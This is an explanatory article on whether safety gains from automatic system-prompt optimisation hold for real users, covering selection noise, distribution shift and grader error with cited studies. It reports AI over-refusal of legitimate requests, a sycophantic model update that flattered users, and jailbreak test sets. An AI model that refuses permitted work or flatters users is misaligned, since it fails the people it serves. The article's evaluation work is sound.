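# Do safety gains from prompt optimisation hold for real users? The effect of the evaluation database

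## How are system prompts optimised for safety, and what is a safety gain?

The developer of a chatbot built on a large language model writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The system prompt sets the product's role and tone and lists the requests it should refuse. The model responds to these instructions together with the user's message, so a new system prompt changes the behaviour of the whole product without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

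The safety part of such a prompt can be very short. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes several wordings of a "refuse-first" policy. The vaguest amount to "put safety first". More explicit ones name direct requests for harmful or illegal help and rule out operational details. The longest also tell the model to translate or summarise harmful text if that is all the user wants, and to ask one question if the intent is unclear. These wordings all express roughly the same policy, and a developer has no obvious way to know which works best without trying them.

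Developers tune the prompt partly because it is often the only part of the system they can change. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that retraining is expensive and needs a lot of data, and that many of the best models are available only through a paid interface that keeps the weights closed. A prompt can also be changed quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and validate their doubts, anger and impulsive plans (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Willison (2025), who blogs about language models, quotes the company's account that staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, before beginning a full rollback on Monday. In the same account, OpenAI admits that the update's offline evaluations had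 generally looked good. The update changed the model rather than the prompt, but it shows that problems can reach users even when offline evaluations look good.

Safety instructions can also cause over-refusal, where a model refuses a request that deserved help or gives a useless answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) describes the extreme case, a model that is useless because it rejects every request, harmful or harmless. Milder over-refusal is easy to produce. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), a hand-written safety prompt made three models safer against attacks that split a harmful request into pieces for the model to assemble. On 100 benign but sensitive queries, tested at three context lengths, the same prompt raised refusals from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7%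 to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b. These rates include only complete refusals, so evasive partial answers would add to them.

### The optimisation loop

A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes, scores and selects prompts, usually with a language model writing the revisions. It needs an evaluation database, which stores test cases and their scoring rules, and a grader, which judges whether each response is a failure. Anthropic's developer guide *Create strong empirical evaluations* describes three kinds of grader. Code is fast and reliable but misses nuance, people are flexible but slow and expensive, and a language model can handle complex judgements at scale once someone has tested its reliability. Because an optimiser may need thousands of judgements, code or a model is more practical than people.

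One round of the loop goes like this:

1. The developer writes a starting prompt and divides the database into cases to learn from, a selection set, and a test set that stays out of sight.
2. The optimiser runs the model under the current prompt on a few of the learning cases.
3. The grader marks the responses, sometimes with a written explanation.
4. A language model receives the prompt, the responses and the marks, and writes a revised prompt.
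5. The optimiser scores the revision on the selection set.
6. It keeps the revision if the score is good enough, discards it otherwise, and goes back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The selection set is the part of the database on which the developer scores candidate prompts to choose which one to keep. Papers in this field usually call it the "validation set", which makes its scores sound more trustworthy than they are. The test set holds cases that neither the optimiser nor the selection step has seen. The developer uses it once, at the end, to score both the starting prompt and the chosen prompt.

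Three optimisers come up repeatedly in this literature, and they differ mainly in step 4.

In *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), a strong model explains in writing how an answer fell short and how the prompt should therefore change, then rewrites the prompt. The new prompt is kept only if it beats the previous one on the selection set.

MIPROv2 builds on a method from *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024). The method first drafts several instructions and sets of worked examples. It then uses a statistical search for the best combination, testing each one it tries on a small random batch and periodically rescoring the highest-scoring combinations on the full training set.

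GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a population of prompts and picks one to revise, favouring those that score best on many individual cases. A language model reflects on the record of a few runs and revises the prompt. If the revision beats the prompt it came from on that small batch, GEPA scores it on the whole selection set. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on that set. Most of the budget goes on this scoring, and Agrawal and colleagues suggest a smaller selection set as one way to reduce the scoring. For a safety application that would be risky, since fewer cases mean noisier scores.

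The reason the revisions help is less clear. Melcer and colleagues gave the revising model deliberately wrong reference answers on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and found no significant drop in test accuracy. Their best guess is that optimisation mostly adds general advice on format and approach, and seldom lessons from individual questions. These were capability tasks, but if safety prompts behave the same way, optimisation may mostly make the model more inclined to refuse in general. That would be consistent with the title of *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*.

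Whatever the method, the optimiser improves only what the score measures. *Masked Erosion* (2026) ran an unmodified copy of GEPA on software agents that handle credentials, with task success as the only score. The experimenters recorded harm but never passed it to the optimiser, and no step in the loop checked the safety content of the rewritten instructions.

Some scores do measure something close to safety, but few of them come from optimised prompts. Agrawal and colleagues include PUPA, a task about delegating work without revealing private details. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the score from 78.57 to 94.47, while Trace, a rival optimiser, lowered it to 74.18. Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, compared all three optimisers with their own system on cases where the right answer depends on who is asking, such as a request to buy tequila from a user with hepatitis. Refusing the unsafe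 requests counts for half the score, and helping with matched harmless ones counts for the other half. MIPROv2 scored 0.641, GEPA 0.669 and TextGrad 0.747. A prompt that refused everything would score 0.5, only 0.141 below MIPROv2 and 0.169 below GEPA. All three optimisers' scores were measured after optimisation, and calculating a gain also requires the starting prompt's score.

### A search small enough to check

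Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, ran a search that optimised directly for safety, and published nearly all the numbers from it. The work was a master's project on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The search chose from a fixed set of options, with no language model writing revisions.

The menu had four instructions, each on or off, which makes 16 possible prompts. One told the model not to follow attempts to bypass its safety rules, and another told it not to go along with role-play that imitates an unsafe system. The third forbade malware and exploit code, and the fourth gave more concrete patterns for refusing harmful coding help. Each prompt could run with one of three filter modes, for a total of 48 configurations. In the filter, a separate classifier estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful. "None" lets every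 response through, "mild" replaces the response with a stock refusal at a probability of 0.5 or more, and "strict" does so at 0.8 or more. Despite its name, "strict" therefore blocks less than "mild".

Abdulkadir tried all 48 configurations on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks (messages written to get a model to break its rules) and 50 benign requests, an exhaustive method called grid search. He then searched the same configurations with Optuna, a standard program that uses earlier results to pick which one to try next. Optuna minimised a weighted sum of the malware failure rate (weighted 0.4), the jailbreak failure rate (0.4), the share of benign requests with responses flagged as harmful (0.1) and delay (0.1). It ran 24 trials on 10 cases from each set, and he reran the best five on all 50 cases from each set.

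He reports that Optuna matched the best grid results with about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. The tenth fits the quick trials alone, 720 runs against 7,200. The reruns add another 750, which brings the total nearer to a fifth. Either way the search worked as a search. Whether it found safer prompts is another matter, as these rows from Abdulkadir's grid show:

| Safety instructions | Filter | Malware failures | Jailbreak failures | Benign cases flagged |
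|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| All four | None | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| None | Mild | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| All four | Mild | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| None | Strict | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| All four | Strict | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

With the filter off, the 15 prompts with at least one safety instruction had malware failure rates between 0.44 and 0.60. Eight did worse than the bare prompt, and the best beat it by 4 percentage points, or two cases out of 50. In the mild mode, the filter scored 0.22 on benign requests both with all four instructions and without them, although Abdulkadir says that combining the instructions with the filter gives better results on these requests than the filter alone.

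The grading is even less reliable. The classifier that filters responses also grades them, a bias that Abdulkadir acknowledges. With the mild filter on, every response that the classifier rated at 0.5 or above has already been replaced with a stock refusal, yet 88% to 90% of jailbreak cases still count as harmful. If the grading cut-off is also 0.5, the cases counted as successful attacks must be refusals. The classifier probably scores the user's message along with the response, and rates a jailbreak as harmful whatever the response is. Abdulkadir calls the benign measure a proxy for over-refusal, but a polite refusal of a harmless request would normally be rated harmless and improve the score, and no other part of the weighted sum penalises a prompt for making the model unhelpful.

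Abdulkadir acknowledges several limits: small samples with wide confidence intervals, English only, two kinds of harm, single messages instead of conversations, hand-picked weights and a narrow set of options. He doesn't mention that he had no test set, so every figure comes from cases that also helped to pick the winning prompts.

### Defining the safety gain

To say how much safer a prompt is, one has to say on what. Let $D$ be a distribution of cases, that is, a source from which test cases or user messages arrive with certain frequencies. The failure rate of a prompt $p$ on $D$ is

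$$R_D(p) = \Pr(\text{the response is a failure}),$$

where the case comes at random from $D$ and the model responds under $p$. Harmful help counts as a failure, and so does over-refusal. Since a prompt can trade one for the other, it is safer to report $R_D$ separately for each stratum, a group of similar cases such as openly harmful requests or legitimate questions on sensitive subjects. The safety gain is the fall in the failure rate from the starting prompt $p_0$ to the optimised prompt $p^\star$:

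$$G_D = R_D(p_0) - R_D(p^\star).$$

The subscript matters because a score can depend on the set of cases used to measure it. In the GEPA runs of *Masked Erosion*, the same starting instructions achieved success rates of 0.444, 0.148 and 0.333 on three selection sets of 27 tasks each. *Masked Erosion* attributes the spread to the different tasks in each set and variation between runs. These are capability scores, but a failure rate is just as hard to interpret if the set of cases isn't given.

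Now write $\hat G_S$ for the gain that a developer measures on the selection set $S$, $D$ for the distribution from which the database came, and $T$ for real traffic, the conversations that actual users have with the deployed system. The developer reports $\hat G_S$ and users experience $G_T$. With a perfect grader, the shortfall splits in two:

$$\hat G_S - G_T = (\hat G_S - G_D) + (G_D - G_T).$$

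The first bracket is selection noise. Any score on a finite set of cases has some error, and an optimiser that keeps the best-scoring of many prompts tends to keep one whose error made it look better than it is. The bracket also contains sampling error in the starting prompt's score, which can be positive or negative.

The second bracket is the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the cases used for selection and the cases met in use. For example, attacks may make up a far larger share of the database than of real traffic. Reweighting counts each stratum by its share of real traffic instead of its share of the database. This can correct a wrong mix, but it can't account for a kind of message that the database lacks altogether. Evaluation awareness can also contribute to this bracket, because a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently on test cases than it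 does with users. Anthropic's guide advises developers to mirror the real distribution of tasks in their test cases, which in effect means keeping this bracket close to zero.

The split follows an older one for image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. They divided each drop into an "adaptivity gap" from tuning on the old test set, a "distribution gap" between old and new images, and random error in the new sample. They attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap, because the models kept almost the same ranking and the later, more heavily tuned ones lost less. They had to compare many models to reach this conclusion, since they could not separate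 the two gaps for a single model. Because they studied image classifiers, their results give no estimate for safety prompts.

A developer with a private database is better placed to separate selection noise from distribution shift. If the test set comes from the same source as the selection set and stays out of the search, the drop in gain between the two sets is an estimate of selection noise, and any further drop on real traffic is an estimate of the effect of distribution shift. In an invented example, an optimiser cuts the failure rate on the selection set from 20% to 8%, a reported gain of 12 points. On the test set the rate falls from 20% to 11%, a gain of 9 points, so selection noise accounts for 3 points of the reported gain. On real traffic, where most messages are harmless, the rate falls from 1% to 0.7%, a gain of 0.3 points, and distribution shift accounts for the other 8.7. No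 prompt could have gained more than 1 point on that traffic, because the failure rate was only 1% to begin with. The proportional reduction also shrank, from 60% on the selection set to 45% on the test set and 30% on real traffic.

Graders make mistakes, which adds a third source of error. Let $\tilde G_D$ be the gain on $D$ as the grader would measure it with unlimited cases. Then

$$\hat G_S - G_T = (\hat G_S - \tilde G_D) + (\tilde G_D - G_D) + (G_D - G_T),$$

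with grader error in the middle. Suppose the grader catches a share $s$ of real failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable responses. The graded failure rate is then $f + (s - f)R_D(p)$. If $s$ and $f$ are the same under both prompts, the stray $f$ cancels in the subtraction and $\tilde G_D = (s - f)G_D$. A grader with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ would show 80% of the true gain, an error on the cautious side. That share is the same at any failure rate, though when real failures are rare most of the grader's flags are false alarms, and a small gain is hard to see among them.

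But a new prompt changes how responses are worded, and this can change $s$ and $f$. A grader that mistakes disclaimers for refusals will give a prompt credit for only adding disclaimers. Abdulkadir's classifier probably made the opposite error. If it marked refusals of jailbreaks as harmful, an instruction that made the model refuse every jailbreak would have received almost no credit in his search.

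## How much of a measured gain comes from choosing the best of many prompts?

If an optimiser writes 20 revisions of a system prompt and none is safer than the original, the best-scoring one will still usually look like an improvement. The size of this apparent gain depends mostly on how many prompts are compared and how many cases each is scored on.

### The size of the effect

Score each case from 0 to 1 and compare every revision with the starting prompt, case by case. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these per-case differences and $n$ the number of cases. The average difference then has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $k$ revisions are all exactly as good as the starting prompt, the best of them will appear to beat it by roughly

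$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{n}}.$$

The approximation comes from the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a normal distribution. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues apply it to prompt optimisers in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) and call it an order-of-magnitude heuristic.

In an invented example, 20 revisions of a prompt are tested on a safety database of 200 cases, with $\sigma = 0.3$. When grades are pass or fail and the two prompts being compared are equally good, $\sigma^2$ is the share of cases where one passes and the other fails, which here is 9%, or 18 of the 200 cases. The standard error is 2.1 percentage points, and the formula gives a measured gain of 5.2 points even if no revision is a real improvement.

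That figure is somewhat too high, because the formula overstates the effect when $k$ is small. The expected maximum of 20 independent normal draws is 1.87 standard errors, but the formula gives 2.45. Using the exact value reduces the spurious gain to 4.0 points. The error is larger for three draws, where the formula gives 1.48 standard errors and the true value is 0.85. Real revisions also differ less than independent draws would. Many are edits of one another, and the optimiser compares them all with the same run of the starting prompt, so their errors are correlated and the luckiest one stands out less.

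Adding test cases reduces the gain that comes from selection more than shortening the search does. Going from 200 cases to 800 halves the noise, while going from 20 revisions to 200 raises the formula's estimate of that gain by only a third.

### Gains that vanished on the test set

Giummarra and colleagues ran two optimisers, GEPA and SkillOpt, on capability tasks and compared the gains with this formula. SkillOpt edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task, and accepts an edit only if the selection score beats the best so far. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several passages, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The test sets held 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 mathematics problems. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, two open-weight models run on local computers. Every search began from a one-line prompt.

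For the four DeepSeek runs they also simulated what pure luck would produce. They took the real per-case differences between the chosen prompt and the starting prompt, shifted them to average zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of $k$ simulated candidates. They did this 20,000 times for each run. All the gains below are in points:

| DeepSeek run | Selection cases | Prompts scored | Formula | Simulated median | Simulated 95th percentile | Gain on selection set | Gain on test set |
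|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 9.1 | +0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 9.8 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

The simulated median is lower than the formula's value in every row, and the relative gap is largest with three prompts. Three of the four selection gains are smaller than the median gain from luck alone, and all three disappeared or became losses on the test set. SkillOpt's 6-point gain on mathematics is three problems out of 50. GEPA's gain on mathematics was above the 95th percentile of gains from luck alone, and about three quarters of it remained on the test set.

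Giummarra and colleagues use the noise scale only as a warning that a small gain is weak evidence. Subtracting the scale from a reported gain as a correction would be a mistake, because the simulation assumes that every candidate is as good as the starting prompt. In GEPA's HotpotQA run, most candidates scored well below the starting prompt, so fewer of them had a real chance of winning by luck.

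SkillOpt lowered the HotpotQA score by 6.2 points, whereas an illusory gain would have left it roughly unchanged. Of 20 proposed edits, SkillOpt accepted one, which told the model to keep attached qualifiers in its answers ("8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211"). The new document passed because it scored 0.8 points better on 100 questions. On the test set, the longer answers matched the reference answers less well, so the new document probably made the model worse at this task.

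The largest reversal was on Qwen, where SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the selection set but lost 3.2 on the test set. The optimised version scored about the same on both sets (0.776 and 0.789), but the starting score was 0.620 on the selection set and 0.822 on the test set, a far larger gap than chance would produce between two samples from one shuffled pool. The test baseline left out SkillOpt's document and wrapper, so the two comparisons probably had different starting points. The reversal is therefore poor evidence of selection noise, but it is a good reason to run the starting prompt in exactly the same set-up on both sets.

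On the same model, GEPA kept the one-line prompt for HotpotQA, so its gain there was zero. It raised test accuracy on mathematics by 7.6 points. In an earlier run of the whole Qwen experiment, three of the four searches chose different prompts or documents, so each of these results could differ if the search were run again.

### Selection sets of 24 cases

GEPA's gains shrank more in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026). The agent searches a fixed collection of documents and writes a report with citations. Its score, from 0 to 1, combines the correctness of the answer with the quality of the citations, and language models do much of the judging. GEPA rewrote the agent's two system prompts, using 24 tasks to learn from and another 24 to choose among the candidate prompts. The test set had 500 tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one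 of the three sets.

On the selection set the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874, a gain of 20.2 points. On the test set it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 7.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 10.7. The gain is real, but a developer who measured it only on the selection set would have overstated it by a factor of more than two and a half. Of the 12.3-point difference between the two gains, 9.3 points arise because the chosen prompts scored higher on the selection set than on the test set, and the other 3 because the starting prompts scored lower on it.

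The measured gap of 12.3 points is about what the formula predicts. The effect size that Lumer and colleagues report implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.32 on the test tasks. With 24 cases and six revisions, the formula gives 12.4 points of selection noise, and the exact expected maximum for independent draws is 8.3 points.

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap, even though nearly half of the winning text was a list of training questions with their answers and sources. The selection tasks shared no topics with the training tasks, and when Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the 24 training questions, the gain was only 9.0 points, close to the gain on new topics. They attribute the gap to selecting from a small sample with a noisy judge.

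Two further searches with different random seeds support this. One gained 29.0 points on the selection set and 13.0 on the test set, and the other gained 14.7 and 11.2. Of the three searches, the one with the lowest selection gain had the second-highest test gain. The gap between selection and test gains ranged from 3.4 to 16.0 points, so a developer can't use the gap from one search to correct the selection gain from the next.

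The part of the gain that held up on test tasks seems to come from general rules, such as making one claim per citation and checking that a page supports the claim. When the optimiser's feedback named the failed criterion, the average gain over two runs fell from 11.8 points during selection to 7.5 on 120 test tasks. When the feedback was a single number, the two-run average fell from a gain of 4.0 points to a loss of 2.1. Scoring each response three times during the search made results more consistent between runs but did not raise the test gain.

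With a selection set this small, a good prompt and a bad one can also get the same score. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, optimised the prompts of a panel of three AI agents that judge whether some evidence supports a claim. On 24 development cases, two of the optimised versions tied at 16 correct, one more than the starting prompts. On 120 held-out cases, those two versions scored 59.2% and 50.8%, and the starting prompts scored 53.3%. So one of the tied versions was an improvement, and the other was probably no better than the starting prompts.

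Even the better version's gain of 5.8 points is uncertain. Ji compared seven alternatives on those 120 cases, and reporting the best of several results on a held-out set turns it into a selection set. The gain's p-value is 0.016 before correction for the seven comparisons and about 0.11 after. A replication on another 120 cases found a gain of 5.0 points, which is encouraging, but simply rerunning the starting prompts moved their score by about 3.3 points.

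### Leaked test cases and hidden failures

A test set loses its value much faster if the optimiser can read it. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested this deliberately on a legal task, deciding whether a statement is hearsay. When the optimiser could not see the 64 test cases, it raised accuracy on them from 68.8% to 73.4%. When it received the same cases as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%. This was a single run with an early version of their optimiser, so the exact difference matters less than the direction. A developer can unintentionally cause the same kind of leak by looking at the test failures, adding an instruction to fix them and reporting the new test score.

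Mitra and Mahmud mainly study what happens to individual cases. They count recoveries (cases that go from wrong to right), regressions (right to wrong) and churn (the total of the two). In another hearsay experiment, a new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini raised the selection score from 76% to 96%. Of the 49 test cases, it fixed seven and broke six, a net gain of one. With GPT-4o-mini, the selection score rose from 68% to 80%, but on the test set the new prompt fixed eight cases and broke nine. In five of their nine combinations of task and model, churn was at least five times the net change.

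Which cases a safety prompt fixes and breaks can matter more than the average. If failures on a test set fall from 30 to 20, the new prompt may have fixed 10 cases and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 15. The average is the same either way, so someone looking only at it would have no reason to read the 15 new failures, some of which may be worse than any the prompt fixed.

High churn also increases selection noise, because churn determines $\sigma$ for pass-or-fail grades. If 27% of cases change outcome, as in the GPT-4.1 Mini example, $\sigma$ is about 0.5, and the standard error on a selection set of 25 cases is about 10 points. A 20-point gain on such a set is only two standard errors, before accounting for the prompt having been picked as the best of several.

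Some churn occurs even when the prompt stays the same, as Mitra and Mahmud found when they ran one prompt twice on the same 42 cases and one outcome changed. Running the starting prompt twice is therefore an easy way to estimate how much churn to expect without any edits. Mitra and Mahmud also tried to reduce churn by telling the optimiser which cases its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. Churn fell from 5.2 to 3.1 of the 25 cases per round, but test accuracy dropped by more than 5 points with or without this feedback.

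Checking individual cases can also show where a genuine gain comes from. Giummarra and colleagues checked every mathematics problem where DeepSeek's result changed after GEPA's optimisation, and found 18 fixed and four broken. In 12 of the 18, the original prompt had produced no readable answer within the length limit. In the other six, its answer was mathematically right but in a format the scorer did not accept. They found no case where the new prompt corrected faulty reasoning. The gain held on the test set because the scorer was the same one used during optimisation. A safety prompt optimised to produce wordings that a grader scores highly would also keep its gain on a test set marked by that grader.

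### When the gap should be small

Selection noise should matter little when there are many cases, few competing prompts and little churn, or when the true gain is much larger than the noise. GEPA's run on MATH-500 with DeepSeek had three prompts, 100 cases and a gain well above the noise. Mitra and Mahmud's searches had at most three revisions each, and the 17 that ended with an edited prompt gained an average of 7.9 points on the selection set and 5.2 on the test set.

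In their results on the privacy task PUPA, GPT-4.1 Mini's share of acceptable responses rose by 23.3 points on the selection set and 26.3 on the test set, where ten cases were fixed and none broken. With only 38 test cases, the size of the gain is uncertain, but nothing suggests that it came from luck. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the edited prompts gained an average of 2.9 points on the selection set and 2.6 on the test set. These averages are close partly because opposite changes in individual models offset each other. With GPT-4o-mini the gain shrank from 5.5 points on the selection set to 2.0 on the test set, while with GPT-4.1 Mini a loss of 0.7 became a gain of 2.3.

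Generalisation bounds offer a more formal reason to expect small gaps. Such a bound guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the true failure rate is no higher than the measured rate plus a margin. For $k$ prompts fixed in advance and a permitted error probability $\delta$, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 20 prompts, 200 cases and 90% confidence, the bound is 11.5 points. This is larger than the 4 or 5 points of selection noise in the earlier example because the bound has to cover unlucky samples as well as average ones, and because it makes no assumption about $\sigma$.

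An optimiser doesn't choose from a fixed list, though. It can write almost anything, and counting every possible prompt in $k$ would make the margin useless. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving each possible prompt $p$ a probability $P(p)$ before looking at the data. For a single chosen prompt, the margin then becomes roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $P$ is uniform over $k$ prompts, $-\ln P(p)$ is $\ln k$. A language model can provide a more useful $P$, because it assigns a probability to any text. A short, natural prompt then has a higher probability, and so a narrower margin, than a long prompt full of special cases.

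Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tested this idea on detecting hate speech in online comments with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 150 to 300 examples and used the bound itself as the score to optimise. The tightest bound, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", put the error rate below 46.8%, and the measured test error was 11.2%. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the guarantee is barely informative, although many bounds for neural networks exceed 100%.

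The bounds are more useful as a reason to prefer short prompts. When Madras and colleagues optimised for accuracy alone, they got a long question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm. Its error rose from 8.7% on the training examples to 14.1% on the test set, while the error of the short prompt "Is this hate speech?" fell from 13.1% to 11.2%. The confidence intervals of the test errors overlap, so this doesn't prove that the shorter prompt is better, but the longer one clearly looked better on the training examples than it was. Madras and colleagues report that work from 2023 obtained much tighter bounds, often within a few percentage points of the true error, with about 10,000 examples. All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so they don't cover transfer to different kinds of data.

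### Choosing by resampling

One proposed remedy changes how the optimiser picks the winning prompt. The optimiser in *ESPO* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) generates about ten candidates and scores them on 30 selection cases. It then draws 20 bootstrap resamples, each made of 30 cases picked at random from the original 30 with repeats allowed. It keeps the candidate that scores best in the most resamples, choosing the shorter prompt if there is a tie.

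ESPO averaged 74.7% accuracy and GEPA 70.9% over seven benchmarks, most of them capability tasks. ESPO also differs from GEPA in how it analyses errors and writes candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resampling. Liu and colleagues report that adding more varied candidates without bootstrap selection lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. This is consistent with selection noise, because when candidates vary more, the highest score is more likely to be due to luck.

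But resampling can't provide information that the 30 cases lack. The candidate with the highest average on the original 30 will usually also win the most resamples, whether it is better or just lucky. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of choosing the wrong prompt falls quickly as the number of resamples grows, as though 20 resamples of 30 cases were equivalent to 600 cases. Their proof assumes that the truly best candidate wins more than half of the resamples, which they acknowledge they did not verify for each dataset. If the 30 cases happen to favour the wrong prompt, more resamples will not correct the choice.

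Bootstrap selection is still useful as a warning. If one prompt scores best in eight of 20 resamples and another in seven, the selection set hasn't separated them, and the developer could reasonably keep the shorter one or score both on new cases. Scoring on new cases is the stronger remedy, because the luck that raised a prompt's score on the first set won't carry over to the second.

### What carries over to safety prompts

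None of these studies optimised a system prompt to reduce harmful responses and over-refusal. PUPA comes closest, since it penalises privacy leaks. The hate-speech task measures classification, not how a chatbot behaves. The sizes of the gaps therefore don't transfer directly to such a prompt, but the arithmetic still applies because it depends only on the number of cases, the number of prompts and how often outcomes change.

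The best of Abdulkadir's 15 unfiltered safety prompts beat the bare prompt by 4 points on 50 malware requests, but luck alone could easily produce a larger gain. If only one request in ten changed outcome between two equally good prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 4.5 points, and the best of 15 independent candidates would appear to gain almost 8 points.

Safety scores also need to be broken down by stratum. Ji's better version fixed seven cases and broke none, and in all seven the original panel had abstained while the new one gave an answer. If safety prompts similarly move a model's threshold for refusing, they will tend to correct its responses to openly harmful requests but make it wrongly refuse legitimate ones on sensitive subjects. Counting recoveries and regressions separately in each stratum would show both effects. The estimates would be noisier, because a stratum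 of 50 cases has twice the standard error of a set of 200.

Choosing the best of many prompts exaggerates the gain more, in relative terms, when failures are rare. If 20 prompts each fail independently on 2% of cases, each should fail about four times on a selection set of 200 cases. But the luckiest of the 20 will average fewer than one failure, and in about three searches out of ten at least one prompt will have none. The developer would typically see the measured failure rate fall from 2% to about 0.4%, a cut of nearly 80%, with no change in safety. In practice, several prompts tend to fail on the same difficult cases, which would make the false gain smaller. A fresh test set would remove the bias, but with only about four failures expected in another 200 cases, it could easily show two or six.

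## How does the mix of test cases decide which prompt wins?

A larger selection set and a fresh test set reduce the role of luck in comparing prompts, but they don't change the mix of cases. If four fifths of the cases in the database are attacks, a prompt that refuses attacks well will tend to win however many cases there are, even if the product's users rarely attack it.

### The average is a weighted sum

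Let $w_j$ be the share of stratum $j$ in a set of cases, and $r_j(p)$ the failure rate of prompt $p$ on that stratum. The overall failure rate is

$$R(p) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(p).$$

The difference between prompts A and B is therefore the sum of $w_j\,(r_j(A) - r_j(B))$. If A is at least as good as B in every stratum, A cannot lose under any mix. If each prompt is better in at least one stratum, the winner depends on the shares $w_j$.

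In an invented example, prompt A is strict and refuses anything that looks risky, while prompt B is more measured. The database consists mostly of harmful requests, and real traffic consists mostly of ordinary ones:

| Stratum | Share of database | Share of traffic | Prompt A fails | Prompt B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Sensitive but legitimate | 15% | 4% | 20% | 6% |
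| Ordinary | 5% | 95% | 2% | 0.5% |
| **Average on the database** | | | **4.7%** | **5.7%** |
| **Average on traffic** | | | **2.7%** | **0.8%** |

A developer who selects on this database ships prompt A, which fails on real traffic more than three times as often as the prompt it beat. The failure rates in the table are exact, so selection noise plays no part in this, and a database of a million cases with the same mix would lead to the same choice.

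A modest change to the database would reverse the result. Suppose it has 200 cases and the developer replaces 20 of the 160 harmful requests with 15 sensitive ones and 5 ordinary ones. Prompt A now scores 6.1% and prompt B 5.6%, so B wins. If the ratio of sensitive to ordinary requests stays the same, B wins whenever harmful requests make up less than about 73% of the database. Few developers would see the choice between 70% and 80% harmful requests as a decision about how the product should behave.

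A stratum with few cases also gives a poor measurement. Ordinary requests make up 95% of traffic, but the original 200-case database has only ten of them. On those ten, prompt A should fail 0.2 times on average and prompt B 0.05 times. In almost four comparisons out of five, both prompts would pass all ten, and the developer would see no difference between them on ordinary requests. The developer would need about 440 ordinary requests for the gap between A's 2% failure rate and B's 0.5% to reach two standard errors, if the two prompts fail independently.

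The mix affects what new prompts say as well as which one wins, because an optimiser bases each revision on a few learning cases. If it uses five per round and 5% of the learning cases are ordinary requests, 77% of rounds contain none. The model that writes the revisions is therefore mostly shown attacks, and will probably write instructions about them.

All this matters only if safety prompts improve results on one stratum at the expense of another. They probably do, if their main effect is to change how readily a model refuses. Abdulkadir's grid shows such a trade-off between two configurations that use the mild filter and both instructions against jailbreaks, and differ only in whether they include the concrete patterns for refusing harmful coding help. Without those patterns, he measured failures on 38% of malware requests and flagged responses on 30% of benign ones. With them, the figures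 were 42% and 16%. Jailbreak failures were 90% in both cases.

With his weights of 0.4 for malware failures and 0.1 for benign flags, and ignoring delay, the configuration without the coding patterns wins by 0.002. He picked the benign-flag weight by hand, and a weight of 0.12 would have made the other configuration win, even if the measurements were exact. The malware difference is only two cases out of 50, so chance could also have reversed the order.

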